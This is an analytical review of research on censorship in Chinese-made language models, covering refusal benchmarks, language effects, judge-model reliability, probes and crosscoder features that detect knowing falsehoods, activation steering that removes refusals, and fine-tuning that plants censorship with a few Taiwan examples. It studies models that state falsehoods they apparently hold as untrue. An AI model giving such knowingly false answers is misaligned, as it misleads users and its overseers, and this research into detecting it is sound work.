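Ozerov places each model on a scale of "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1, where mixed answers count as 0. Readers of his chart can choose to count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or exclude them. If the score is an average, a model that refuses 60 questions out of 100, criticises China in 20 answers and supports it in 20 would score 0 when refusals count as 0 or are excluded, and +0.6 when they count as +1. A model that refuses as often as DeepSeek's could therefore look neutral or strongly pro-China depending only on how the reader chooses to count refusals.

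Other reports do not separate refusals from false answers. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of protests in Hong Kong in 2019, and says that the model "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". Not acknowledging the suppression could mean refusing to answer, leaving out the violence or denying that it happened. The claim about memory is probably wrong, because Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models occasionally answer questions about Tiananmen correctly, although they often say false things about it.

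*InfoOps Bench* tested whether models would write about such facts. It asked them for social media posts promoting the 50 claims critical of China and, for comparison, 50 uncontroversial political facts. A model counted as complying if its post stated the claim at full strength or exaggerated it.

| Model | Complied on uncontroversial facts | Complied on China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
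| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 18-point drop suggests that some of the claims are sensitive or contestable enough to make an American model cautious too. The drops for DeepSeek and Kimi are several times larger. GLM 5.2 behaves much like the Western models, which matches the frank answer from the related GLM-5.3 Flash.

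Moonshot, Kimi's provider, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts at its API before the model could answer, and the researchers counted these as refusals. This explains only part of Kimi's drop, because even if Kimi had complied with all 55, its rate would have risen only to about 52%. The remaining failures could be refusals or posts that softened the claim, and the published rates don't distinguish between them. They also don't measure how often a model would state something false when asked directly about Tiananmen.

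### Whether the language of the question matters

Most of the evidence suggests that models follow the Chinese government's line more closely in Chinese than in English, though the size of the difference varies. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's bias was highest in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), lower in Traditional Chinese (standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong), and nearly absent in English.

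The rating company NewsGuard found a smaller gap between English and Mandarin, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models*. It tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from state-affiliated media, and they gave a wrong answer or dodged the question 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. These figures count false answers and evasions together, so the models could have refused more in one language and said more false things in the other. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, reports almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

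Ozerov found that most American models also gave more pro-China answers in Chinese, although the effect was much larger in Chinese models. Training data is one likely cause, because Chinese-language text contains more of the government's views. He also suspected that models use the language to guess where the user is. To test this, he told the models in a hidden instruction that they were working for a company in a particular country. Placing the company in the United States generally made the Chinese models less pro-China. The weights were the same, so a model's state-aligned answer in one setting does not show that it would give the same answer in another.

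*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports the opposite pattern for Taiwan. DeepSeek Chat passed one of the ten questions in English and five in Chinese. Kimi K2.5 passed two in English and one in Chinese, the older Qwen 2.5 passed three in English and two in Chinese, and Qwen3 Max failed every question in both languages. According to the study, this suggests that the developers deliberately aimed propaganda at English speakers.

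The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If DeepSeek Chat's one English pass was on a question it also passed in Chinese, its result changed on four questions, all in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. The gaps for Kimi and Qwen 2.5 are one question each. The Chinese questions were also in Traditional characters, which may have led the models to answer as they would for a reader in Taiwan.

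### Who judges the answers

Some questions have a factual answer that does not depend on the judge's politics. Chinese soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, so a reply that denies this is false. Whether Taiwan is a country depends partly on the definition of a country, and most governments do not formally recognise it as one. A balanced answer can explain both sides of that dispute. But a test that rewarded balance on the Tiananmen killings could favour a reply that gave a false denial the same weight as the evidence.

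A model's score on the Taiwan benchmark can depend heavily on the scoring rules. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored the answers himself, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases. Answers containing phrases such as "inalienable part" of China or "One China principle" failed automatically, so a model would fail for accurately explaining that Beijing considers Taiwan an inalienable part of China while Taiwan governs itself. A passing answer also had to acknowledge the island's sovereignty, so "Taipei" alone might not pass as an answer to "What is the capital of Taiwan?" Qwen3 Max's score of zero is still striking, but we can't tell from it how many of the model's answers were false.

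Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or portrays the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Some official positions are correct, so a true statement can meet this definition. His scores are useful for comparing the models' political stances, but a high score does not mean a model gives false answers.

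Many of those who evaluate the models have an interest in the result. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek hides key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when asked about Estonia's security, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Western developers also evaluate their own models. Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness (Fortune, 2026).

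Different measures can also give different numbers for the same model. Interpretic AI's judge labelled 87% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers to sensitive questions as censored. The American laboratory Nous Research found propaganda in 22% of that model's answers, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. A refusal may count as censorship without being propaganda, and each organisation used its own set of questions. Both have released altered versions of the model, so self-interest does not explain the gap.

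Researchers now often use another language model to grade answers, because people cannot read tens of thousands of them. *InfoOps Bench* used Mistral Small 3.1, which agreed with human labels on compliance 92.3% of the time. That error rate is too small to explain DeepSeek V4 Flash's 78-point drop, but it could explain GLM 5.2's 7-point drop. Mistral agreed with human labels only 84.6% of the time on whether a post exaggerated, preserved or softened a claim. Model judges may therefore be least reliable on the distinctions that matter most for telling an omission from a false assertion.

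A judge model may also favour models that resemble it. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers and Claude models took the top places. The result may be fair, since human experts validated the judge and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also ranked near the top. A simple check would be to grade the same answers with another developer's model. A Chinese model would be a poor judge of answers about China if its censorship training led it to accept official claims as accurate.

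The judge's instructions can also influence the scores. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a prompt that describes what Chinese bias may look like before showing the judge the answer, which could make the judge more likely to find bias. The judge must choose among labels that include "bending key facts" and "lying", and the boundary between these two is unclear. A judge can check from the answer whether a statement is false, but calling it a lie also requires evidence that the model has learned the correct fact.

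## Do the models hold the facts that their answers deny?

When a model says there is no evidence of detention camps in Xinjiang, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model ever learned about the camps. It may not have, because its training text left them out or contained mostly official denials. Or it may have learned about them in pretraining and later been trained to say something else.

A model that lacks a fact can reason soundly from the information it has and still reach a false conclusion, but a model that represents the fact as true has to ignore or contradict it to reach the same conclusion.

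Both explanations can apply to the same model. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to a true statement and several false ones, using 31 facts on eight sensitive topics. An 8-billion-parameter model gave a much higher probability to the statement that the Chinese government deployed military forces against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square than to false claims, such as that the protests ended peacefully (a margin of +17.96). But it gave a higher probability to a false alternative than to the true statement that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre (−17.56). The first result suggests that the model has the basic fact. The second is ambiguous, because a censored web contains few descriptions of its own censorship and the model may not have learned about it. The wording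 and length of a sentence also affect its probability.

### How Casademunt and colleagues built their test

Casademunt and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether models lack the facts or suppress them. They used GPT-5.2 to write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Liu Xiaobo. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. The team kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used ten to tune its methods and tested on the other 90.

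This selection favours questions that Qwen3-32B answers falsely. A question it always refused would average 50, while one it answered falsely three times and correctly twice would average 40, so the team was more likely to keep the second. The results therefore don't measure how often Qwen3-32B says false things about China in general. With only five answers per question, some of the low averages were also due to chance, and the model would probably score slightly higher if asked again.

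The team also needed a list of facts a good answer should contain. GPT-4.1-mini, an American model that the team considered similar in ability to the two Qwen models it studied most closely, answered each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims. The team merged near-duplicates, dropped claims that appeared in fewer than three of the 20 answers and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, the facts include that he helped draft the manifesto Charter 08 and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired the manifesto. If the American models shared a mistaken belief, it could end up on the list, and a censored model would then lose marks for a correct answer.

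Each tested model answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash marked each fact as mentioned, absent or contradicted in each answer, counting vague answers as absent. It also scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness. Across the ten answers, a fact counted as recovered if the model mentioned it more often than it contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true.

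### How many facts the models could produce

Under ordinary questioning, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking recovered just over 26% of the facts, contradicted 44% and never mentioned the other 30%. The team then fine-tuned it on conversations in which an assistant gives an answer, sometimes a deceptive one, and then says truthfully whether that answer was honest. None of these conversations were about the sensitive topics. The fine-tuned model recovered 73% of the facts, including at least six in ten of those that ordinary questioning had missed.

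The team also tried methods that change only the prompt. One placed unrelated questions with accurate answers before the sensitive question, and another presented the question outside the usual chat format. The three largest models were too big for the team to fine-tune, so it tested them with these two methods alone. The table shows the method that recovered the most facts from each model:

| Model | Recovered: ordinary questions | Recovered: best method | Contradicted: ordinary questions | Contradicted: same method |
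|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 73.2% | 43.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 30.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 32.2% | 7.2% |

GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the facts, recovered 97.8% of them, so R1 came close to the practical maximum. The team chose the questions based on Qwen3-32B's mistakes, not R1's, so the selection doesn't explain R1's poor result under ordinary questioning.

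A single ordinary answer from Qwen3-32B contained 45% of the facts on average, while ten answers together contained 69%. When the team asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions, the model replied once that the government had always been committed to protecting them. With one of the altered prompts, it replied that the government had allegedly restricted the Uyghur language in schools and replaced it with Mandarin. The team ran most tests on the two smaller Qwen models with reasoning switched off, and switching it on changed little.

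### Why the facts must have come from the model

The honesty training did not mention Charter 08, so it cannot have taught the model where Charter 08 came from. The prompting methods did not change the weights. Claude wrote some of the training conversations that Casademunt and colleagues tried, so they also considered whether the models might have picked up facts from a Western model. But conversations written by Qwen models generally worked better, and they used ones from Qwen3-32B for the main test.

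Guessing could explain some of the gain. One question asks why an incident in the Hong Kong metro on 31 August 2019 became a focus of distrust, and one of its reference facts is that large protests were taking place in Hong Kong that year, which a model could infer from the question. Longer answers also have more chances to mention a fact, and an invented detail does not lower the fact count unless it contradicts a reference fact. But a model that was mostly guessing would contradict more facts as it said more, and in all five models contradictions fell sharply as recovery rose.

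The methods may not work by making the models more honest. Filling the prompt with random chat also improved Qwen3-32B's answers, as did fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and replies. The improvement from Alpaca largely disappeared when the team replaced its replies with ones written by a DeepSeek model. The team suggests that the original replies might have moved the models towards non-Chinese values. If so, the facts were still already in the weights, but the training may have changed whose account of events the model gives.

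### Why some falsehoods remained

No method removed every falsehood. After honesty training, 37% of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's individual answers still contradicted at least one fact, down from 45%. This small model may lack some of these facts or have learned false versions of them. The censorship training may also have partly survived. The scoring adds a little noise, since even GPT-4.1-mini contradicted a listed fact in 4% of its answers.

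Removing refusals did not reduce falsehoods. The team tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that other developers had altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. Its refusals fell from 18% of responses to under 1%, but the share of responses that contradicted a fact rose from 45% to 58%. Among responses that weren't refusals, that share rose only from about 55% to 58%, so most of the increase came from the model answering more questions. In this model, at least, the tendency to refuse seems separate from the tendency to say false things.

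### Can the models recognise their own false answers?

A model that lacks a fact should struggle to notice when an answer contradicts that fact. Casademunt and colleagues gave each of the two smaller Qwen models its own answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether they were accurate. They measured the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers a model flags and the share of truthful answers it accepts. Guessing would score 50%.

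| Judge | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the answers | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-32B judged its own answers nearly as well as the uncensored model did. The gap was larger for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which flagged 96% of its false answers but also 29% of its truthful ones. Both results count against the worry that censorship training leads these models to accept official claims as accurate. But the team left out ambiguous answers, which made the task easier. A model could also have flagged some answers because they sounded like propaganda, even if it couldn't identify which facts were wrong.

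The models did worse when asked directly whether their last response had been inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy fell to 75%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 34%, worse than guessing, because it reported a problem after 21% of its false answers and 52% of its truthful ones. A model's denial that it said anything false is therefore poor evidence of which facts it holds.

### What probes add

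Researchers can also look for the difference between true and false answers inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability that the answer is deceptive = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

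Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training the probe sets w and b but doesn't change the model. If the probe works on new text, the activations must contain information that separates the two kinds of answer, though the model may not use that information.

Casademunt and colleagues trained their probes on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, an assistant made the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. On the answers about China, the probes reached a balanced accuracy of 83% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 71% for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B probe wrongly flagged 43% of the truthful answers.

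These probes may respond more to signs that the model is playing a dishonest role than to whether a statement is true. When the team tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, they had AUROC scores of only 0.53 and 0.61. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes did better on a set of role-play conversations, scoring about 0.8 at telling deceptive answers from honest ones.

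The probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained on far more data, 163,016 conversations. In half of them, an assistant says something false, usually by contradicting a fact established earlier in the conversation. The study tested five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3 on Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions. After each answer, it added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". In every model with at least 9 billion parameters, all four types of probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more. A simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to "No" and "Yes", scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models and 1.00 on Kimi K3.

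In the 2-billion-parameter model, the probes scored only 0.61 to 0.80. A model that small may lack many of the facts, and so could not detect that its answers are false. But the probes also did badly on the smallest models in a test about sabotage by AI agents, so missing facts may not be the reason.

The high scores come from the clearest cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and the study used only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The remaining honest answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model. If those questions were mostly on milder subjects, a probe could score well just by telling the subjects apart. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would rule this out.

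### An internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the information affects what the model says. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

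A crosscoder is a separate network that breaks down the activations of two models into a common set of features, which are directions that tend to correspond to recognisable patterns in text. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for Qwen alone and 5% for Llama alone. They found a Qwen-only feature that they called "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party.

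They tested it by adding the feature to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + strength × (highest natural level of the feature) × (direction of the feature)

Qwen normally refused to answer a prompt about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature made it produce propaganda, while subtracting the feature led to a more truthful answer. Claude Opus 4.1 rated responses to 30 prompts from 1 to 5 on how closely they followed the party's narratives. Ratings rose when the feature was added and fell when it was subtracted, and the text stayed coherent. The same procedure had almost no effect on Llama.

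The feature also scored 5 out of 5 on a separate test of whether it was exclusive to Qwen. For this test, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated the feature into Llama's activations by another method and compared its effects on the two models. They found the feature again each time they retrained the crosscoder with different random starting points or smaller reserved shares. They also found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

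The more truthful answer about Tiananmen suggests that Qwen3-8B held facts that the feature was helping to suppress. But switching off a restriction does not always produce accurate output. When Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted a feature that made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, the model stopped refusing but usually made the text up.

Another experiment on Qwen3-8B gave a different result. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), researchers removed a direction associated with political sensitivity from four models and gave them 32 prompts. Three then answered accurately. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but also lost knowledge of the subjects, which suggests that this direction carried some of the facts as well as the censorship. The two experiments may have changed different directions in the model, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But a false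 answer from an altered model is weak evidence that the original lacked the fact, because the alteration may have removed it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that the feature their crosscoder found could reflect deliberate training or patterns in the data. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, which few people would take as evidence of state censorship.

### Is "lie" the right word?

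In ordinary use, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive someone. Casademunt and colleagues use the word more loosely. Their judge labels a response a "lie" whenever it explicitly contradicts a reference fact, regardless of what the model knows. *Telling FIBS* uses the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement the model believes to be false, and deliberately leaves intent out of the definition.

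There is good evidence that the models have learned many of the facts in this research, but it is harder to show that they believe them. A model that has read both foreign reporting and official Chinese statements can reproduce either, and may have learned the first only as what foreign journalists say. Some of the prompting methods encourage this kind of reproduction by asking for the account that an unbiased speaker would give. Tests in which models judge their own answers are better evidence of belief, because the model has to call one account inaccurate. However, the political test in *Telling FIBS* labelled answers by whether Claude judged them false, and did not separately check what each model believed.

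The probes in *Telling FIBS* were most accurate when they read the activations after the model had finished its answer and been asked whether it was truthful. This shows that the model can represent its answer as false after writing it, but not that it represented the truth while writing. Training may have attached a stock reply to the topic, which the model could produce without using the facts or reasoning about the subject at all, so it would not need to reason around the truth. R1's empty reasoning traces are consistent with this.

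The clearest evidence of a model avoiding facts comes from traces such as QwQ-32B's on Tiananmen, in which the model described the killings and then planned to leave out the details. But it then refused to answer, so it made no false statement. If a model set out the facts in its trace and then planned to deny them, that would be much closer to a lie in the ordinary sense. Even then, the model might only be following a learned rule about what to say on the topic, without aiming to make the user believe something false.

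## Does reasoning first make the answer more truthful?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. R1's answer can therefore draw on the events of June 1989 if the model first describes them in its reasoning trace. With an empty trace, the model has only the question to work from, and the most likely continuation may be a stock reply learned in training. So if censorship works by stopping the model from reasoning, getting it to reason again should also bring back the uncensored answer.

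Alternatively, a sensitive topic could trigger the empty trace and the stock reply separately, as two behaviors learned in the same training. They would still appear together, but the model would give the stock reply even if it were made to reason first. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes too.

### When R1 has to reason

Naseh and colleagues ran this experiment on R1 itself, getting it to begin reasoning on the 10,030 prompts it had censored. On 9,815 of them (97.86%), it then produced a full trace and an answer that was neither a refusal nor a slogan. On 202, it wrote a full trace but still ended with a refusal or a stock answer, and it refused the remaining 13 outright.

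Little of this is due to chance, because R1 also censored almost all of the same prompts when they were translated into Chinese. The result is strong evidence that R1's stock replies depend on something the team changed.

This result is weaker evidence that the reasoning itself made the difference. The team changed both R1's input and its reasoning trace, and an unusual input alone can weaken censorship. For example, Qwen3-32B gave better answers when Casademunt and colleagues filled its prompt with unrelated chat. A useful control would change R1's input in a similar way but leave the trace empty.

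An uncensored answer can still be wrong, and Naseh and colleagues did not count factual errors as censorship. They measured accuracy only by comparing R1 with R1-1776, a decensored version that Perplexity released in 2025, on 600 of the prompts. For each prompt, a language model chose the more accurate answer. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. For example, GPT-4.1 preferred R1's answer about the dissident Qin Yongmin because R1-1776 had wrongly described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

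A judge that has to choose between two answers will prefer one even if both are wrong, so R1 could win most of these comparisons and still make frequent errors. GPT-4.1 also judged R1's answers to be closer to o3-mini-high's than R1-1776's were in about 70% of cases, but this too shows only which of the two did better. The team did not check R1's new answers against a list of facts.

### When a distilled model has to skip its reasoning

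Rager and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, using an empty trace to make the Llama-based distilled model skip its reasoning on 100 queries it did not normally refuse. It refused three, including one about types of tea and their origins.

All 100 queries were on harmless topics, such as a cookie recipe, the rules of chess and growing tomatoes, and none concerned Chinese politics. The test therefore shows that an empty trace is not enough to make the model refuse. This fits the team's observation that the model also skips its reasoning before some short, harmless replies, which it may have learned to do from DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples.

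The test can't show how an empty trace affects responses on sensitive subjects. The team would have needed mild political questions that the model normally reasons about and answers to test this. They also counted only refusals, so they would have missed answers that became less accurate without the reasoning.

Rager and colleagues argue that an empty trace still pushes the model towards refusing, even when it goes on to answer. Before it chooses a token, a model gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. The team compared the logits of "Sorry" and "Okay" at the first position after the trace:

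S = (logit of "Sorry" − logit of "Okay", after an empty trace) / (logit of "Sorry" − logit of "Okay", after a normal trace)

They found S = 3.43 ± 1.21 and interpret any value above 1 as a sign that the empty trace makes refusal more likely. This interpretation is correct only if "Sorry" scores higher than "Okay" after a normal trace. If "Sorry" is 2 points ahead after a normal trace and 6.86 points ahead after an empty one, S is 3.43 and the model has moved towards refusing. S is also 3.43 if "Sorry" is 2 points behind after a normal trace and 6.86 points behind after an empty one, but in that case the model has moved away from refusing.

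The ratio alone does not show which of these happened. On questions about tomatoes and chess, "Sorry" may well have started with the lower logit. The model's usual refusal also begins with "I am sorry", so the logit of "Sorry" measures refusal only indirectly. The three refusals support the team's interpretation, but only weakly because there are so few.

### A direction that controls skipped reasoning

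Cyberey and Evans changed the model's activations and left the prompt alone, which avoids the problem of an altered input. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based distilled model, which skips its reasoning if it starts with a double line break and reasons if it starts with a single one. They used this to score each prompt:

suppression score = probability of a double line break − probability of a single line break

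If the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the score is 0.85 and the model will almost certainly skip its reasoning. A score near −1 means it will almost certainly reason.

The team divided its prompts into high-, middle- and low-scoring groups. It recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, at every layer of the model, and measured how they differed from the middle group's average. It averaged these differences separately for the high and low groups, giving more weight to prompts with more extreme scores, and scaled both averages to the same length. It subtracted the low group's average from the high group's to get a direction for skipped reasoning. The team then picked the layer where this direction best matched the scores, ignoring layers close to the output.

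To steer the model, the team applied this change as it processed and wrote text:

new activations = old activations − (their component along the direction) + strength × (scaled direction)

At a strength of 0, the model was about equally likely to reason or skip its reasoning. Negative strengths made it more likely to reason, and positive strengths less likely. On new prompts, the activations for politically sensitive questions lay furthest along the direction on average, followed by those for harmful requests and then harmless ones. This order matches how often the model left its trace empty on each kind of prompt.

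The steering direction was built from the probabilities of line breaks, so it should be able to change them. The model's answers are more informative than that change. At a strength of −1, the model listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square crackdown is a taboo subject in China, including political suppression and government censorship. The model evidently had some relevant knowledge that it did not normally share. However, the team gives only example answers and does not report how accurate the steered model was overall.

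The Taiwan example is harder to interpret. Without steering, the model skipped its reasoning and affirmed the One China principle. With steering at −0.5, it reasoned normally and acknowledged that the issue was complex. At −1.5, it called Taiwan an independent nation. If the direction only switched reasoning on, steering harder should not have changed the model's position once it was reasoning.

The direction probably also carries some political content. Since the model skipped its reasoning mainly on sensitive prompts, the high and low groups may differ partly because one contains more political subjects. The model's shift from the One China principle to calling Taiwan independent could also be random variation between answers. Either way, the shift is a change of political stance, which does not show that the model became more truthful.

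### Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

Casademunt and colleagues provide the most direct test of truthfulness, because they scored answers to their 90 questions against known facts. Qwen3-32B suits the comparison because Alibaba trained it to answer both with and without reasoning, fine-tuning it on a mixture of both kinds of examples (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). When a user turns reasoning off, the template inserts an empty trace and the model answers after it. An empty trace is therefore a normal way for Qwen3-32B to begin an answer on any subject.

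The table shows the results under ordinary questioning. Refusals lower the honesty score too, because it reflects completeness as well as accuracy.

| Model | Reasoning | Honesty score | Facts mentioned per answer | Answers contradicting a fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 42.1 | 48.3% | 36.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | "Off" | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
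| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | On | 14.2 | 13.3% | 44.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Reasoning first made almost no difference to how truthful Qwen3-32B's answers were. With reasoning, the honesty score fell by 0.7 points, well within the variation the team reports, and the share of answers that contradicted a fact did not change. Across ten answers to each question, the model recovered 74% of the facts with reasoning and 69% without it, which could be a small benefit or noise. These results don't exclude an effect of a few points, but they do rule out one as large as the change that Naseh and colleagues saw in R1's refusals and slogans.

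The results for the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the model wrote a trace even when the team tried to prevent it. Its honesty score was three points lower in the normal setting, but it reasoned in both settings, so the difference can't be the effect of reasoning compared with no reasoning.

### Why R1 and Qwen3 might differ

One explanation is that the two companies trained censorship into different parts of the response. If DeepSeek's political examples mostly paired an empty trace with a stock reply, R1's training would have included few examples of reasoning that leads to a censored answer. When made to write a trace, R1 would then work through the question as it does on other topics. If Alibaba instead trained Qwen3 to give censored answers with or without a trace, switching reasoning on would not make its answers more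 truthful.

This explanation is an inference from the models' behaviour, as neither company has disclosed which political examples it used. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen3-8B that made the model produce propaganda when strengthened, which fits this explanation. Training therefore seems to have affected the content of Qwen3's answers.

R1's censorship also seems to affect the traces it does write. On questions about Taiwan, they repeat the Chinese government's official position. Because R1 did worse on these questions than DeepSeek Chat, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* suggests that advanced reasoning comes with more thorough censorship. But the two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused R1's lower score.

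The two teams also measured different things, which could account for much of the apparent difference between the models. Qwen3-32B refused only about 7% of the time, but more than a third of its answers contradicted a fact. Under Naseh and colleagues' rules, many of these answers could have counted as uncensored if they avoided slogans. R1's answers after reasoning might contain just as many false claims. Scoring R1's restored answers against Casademunt and colleagues' facts would show whether the models differ.

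### Newer reasoning models

Casademunt and colleagues also tested three larger models with reasoning enabled. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, scored 15.3 for honesty, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 26.9, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 27.1. About 38% of R1-0528's answers contradicted a fact, as did about 44% of the answers from each of the other two. The team did not test these models with reasoning off, because the models' developers had not trained them to work that way.

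These low scores show that enabling reasoning does not guarantee truthful answers. They don't show whether reasoning itself helps, because a model with reasoning enabled can still leave its trace empty. R1-0528's low score is consistent with the hypothesis if the model skipped its reasoning on most of the questions, as the original R1 probably would have, but counts against it if the model wrote full traces and then gave false answers. The team scored only the answers, so its figures don't show which happened.

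R1-0528's score rose to 76.9 when the prompt also contained unrelated questions with accurate answers. Reasoning was enabled in both conditions, so that can't explain the improvement. The traces often included a remark that the user had already asked a wide range of factual questions, followed by an answer to the sensitive one. This suggests that the model's reasoning can affect whether it complies, although the reason stated in a trace may not be what caused the answer.

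*Refusal Steering* (2025) gives an example from another reasoning model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. In its ordinary reasoning mode, the model refused to say what young Chinese people think of their country's political system. When the researchers changed its activations to make refusals less likely, it gave a balanced answer that did not turn into criticism of China.

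## What happens to reasoning when censorship is deliberately trained into a model?

Researchers can test how censorship training affects reasoning by training copies of one model on the same data and adding censored answers to the training data for only some of them. If the copies then reason differently, the cause must be either the added answers or chance. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect in this way. R1 censors more than DeepSeek-V3, but it also had different fine-tuning examples, different rewards and far more training in mathematics, any of which could explain a difference in their scores.

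### Adding Taiwan answers to a reasoning dataset

Naseh and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba chat model. To teach it to reason, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked examples from *s1* (2025), a project that produced reasoning models from very little data. They trained a control copy on only these examples, and six other copies on the same examples plus 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 questions about Taiwan. Each question came with a censored answer from R1, which had an empty trace followed by official slogans. They trained every copy on its data five times over. Even with 30 questions, the Taiwan examples made up less than 3% of the data.

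The copies learned to censor from few examples. After training on 10 examples about Taiwan, the model censored 82% of 200 Taiwan questions it had not seen, and after training on 30 it censored 95.5%.

The team then gave every copy three standard tests. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

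| Taiwan examples added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| 0 (control) | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

### Did the scores fall?

AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The control solved five and the censored copies solved between three and seven, which is no evidence of harm. On GPQA, no censored copy scored below the control. That test could still miss a modest loss, because the difference between two copies' scores has a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 5 points.

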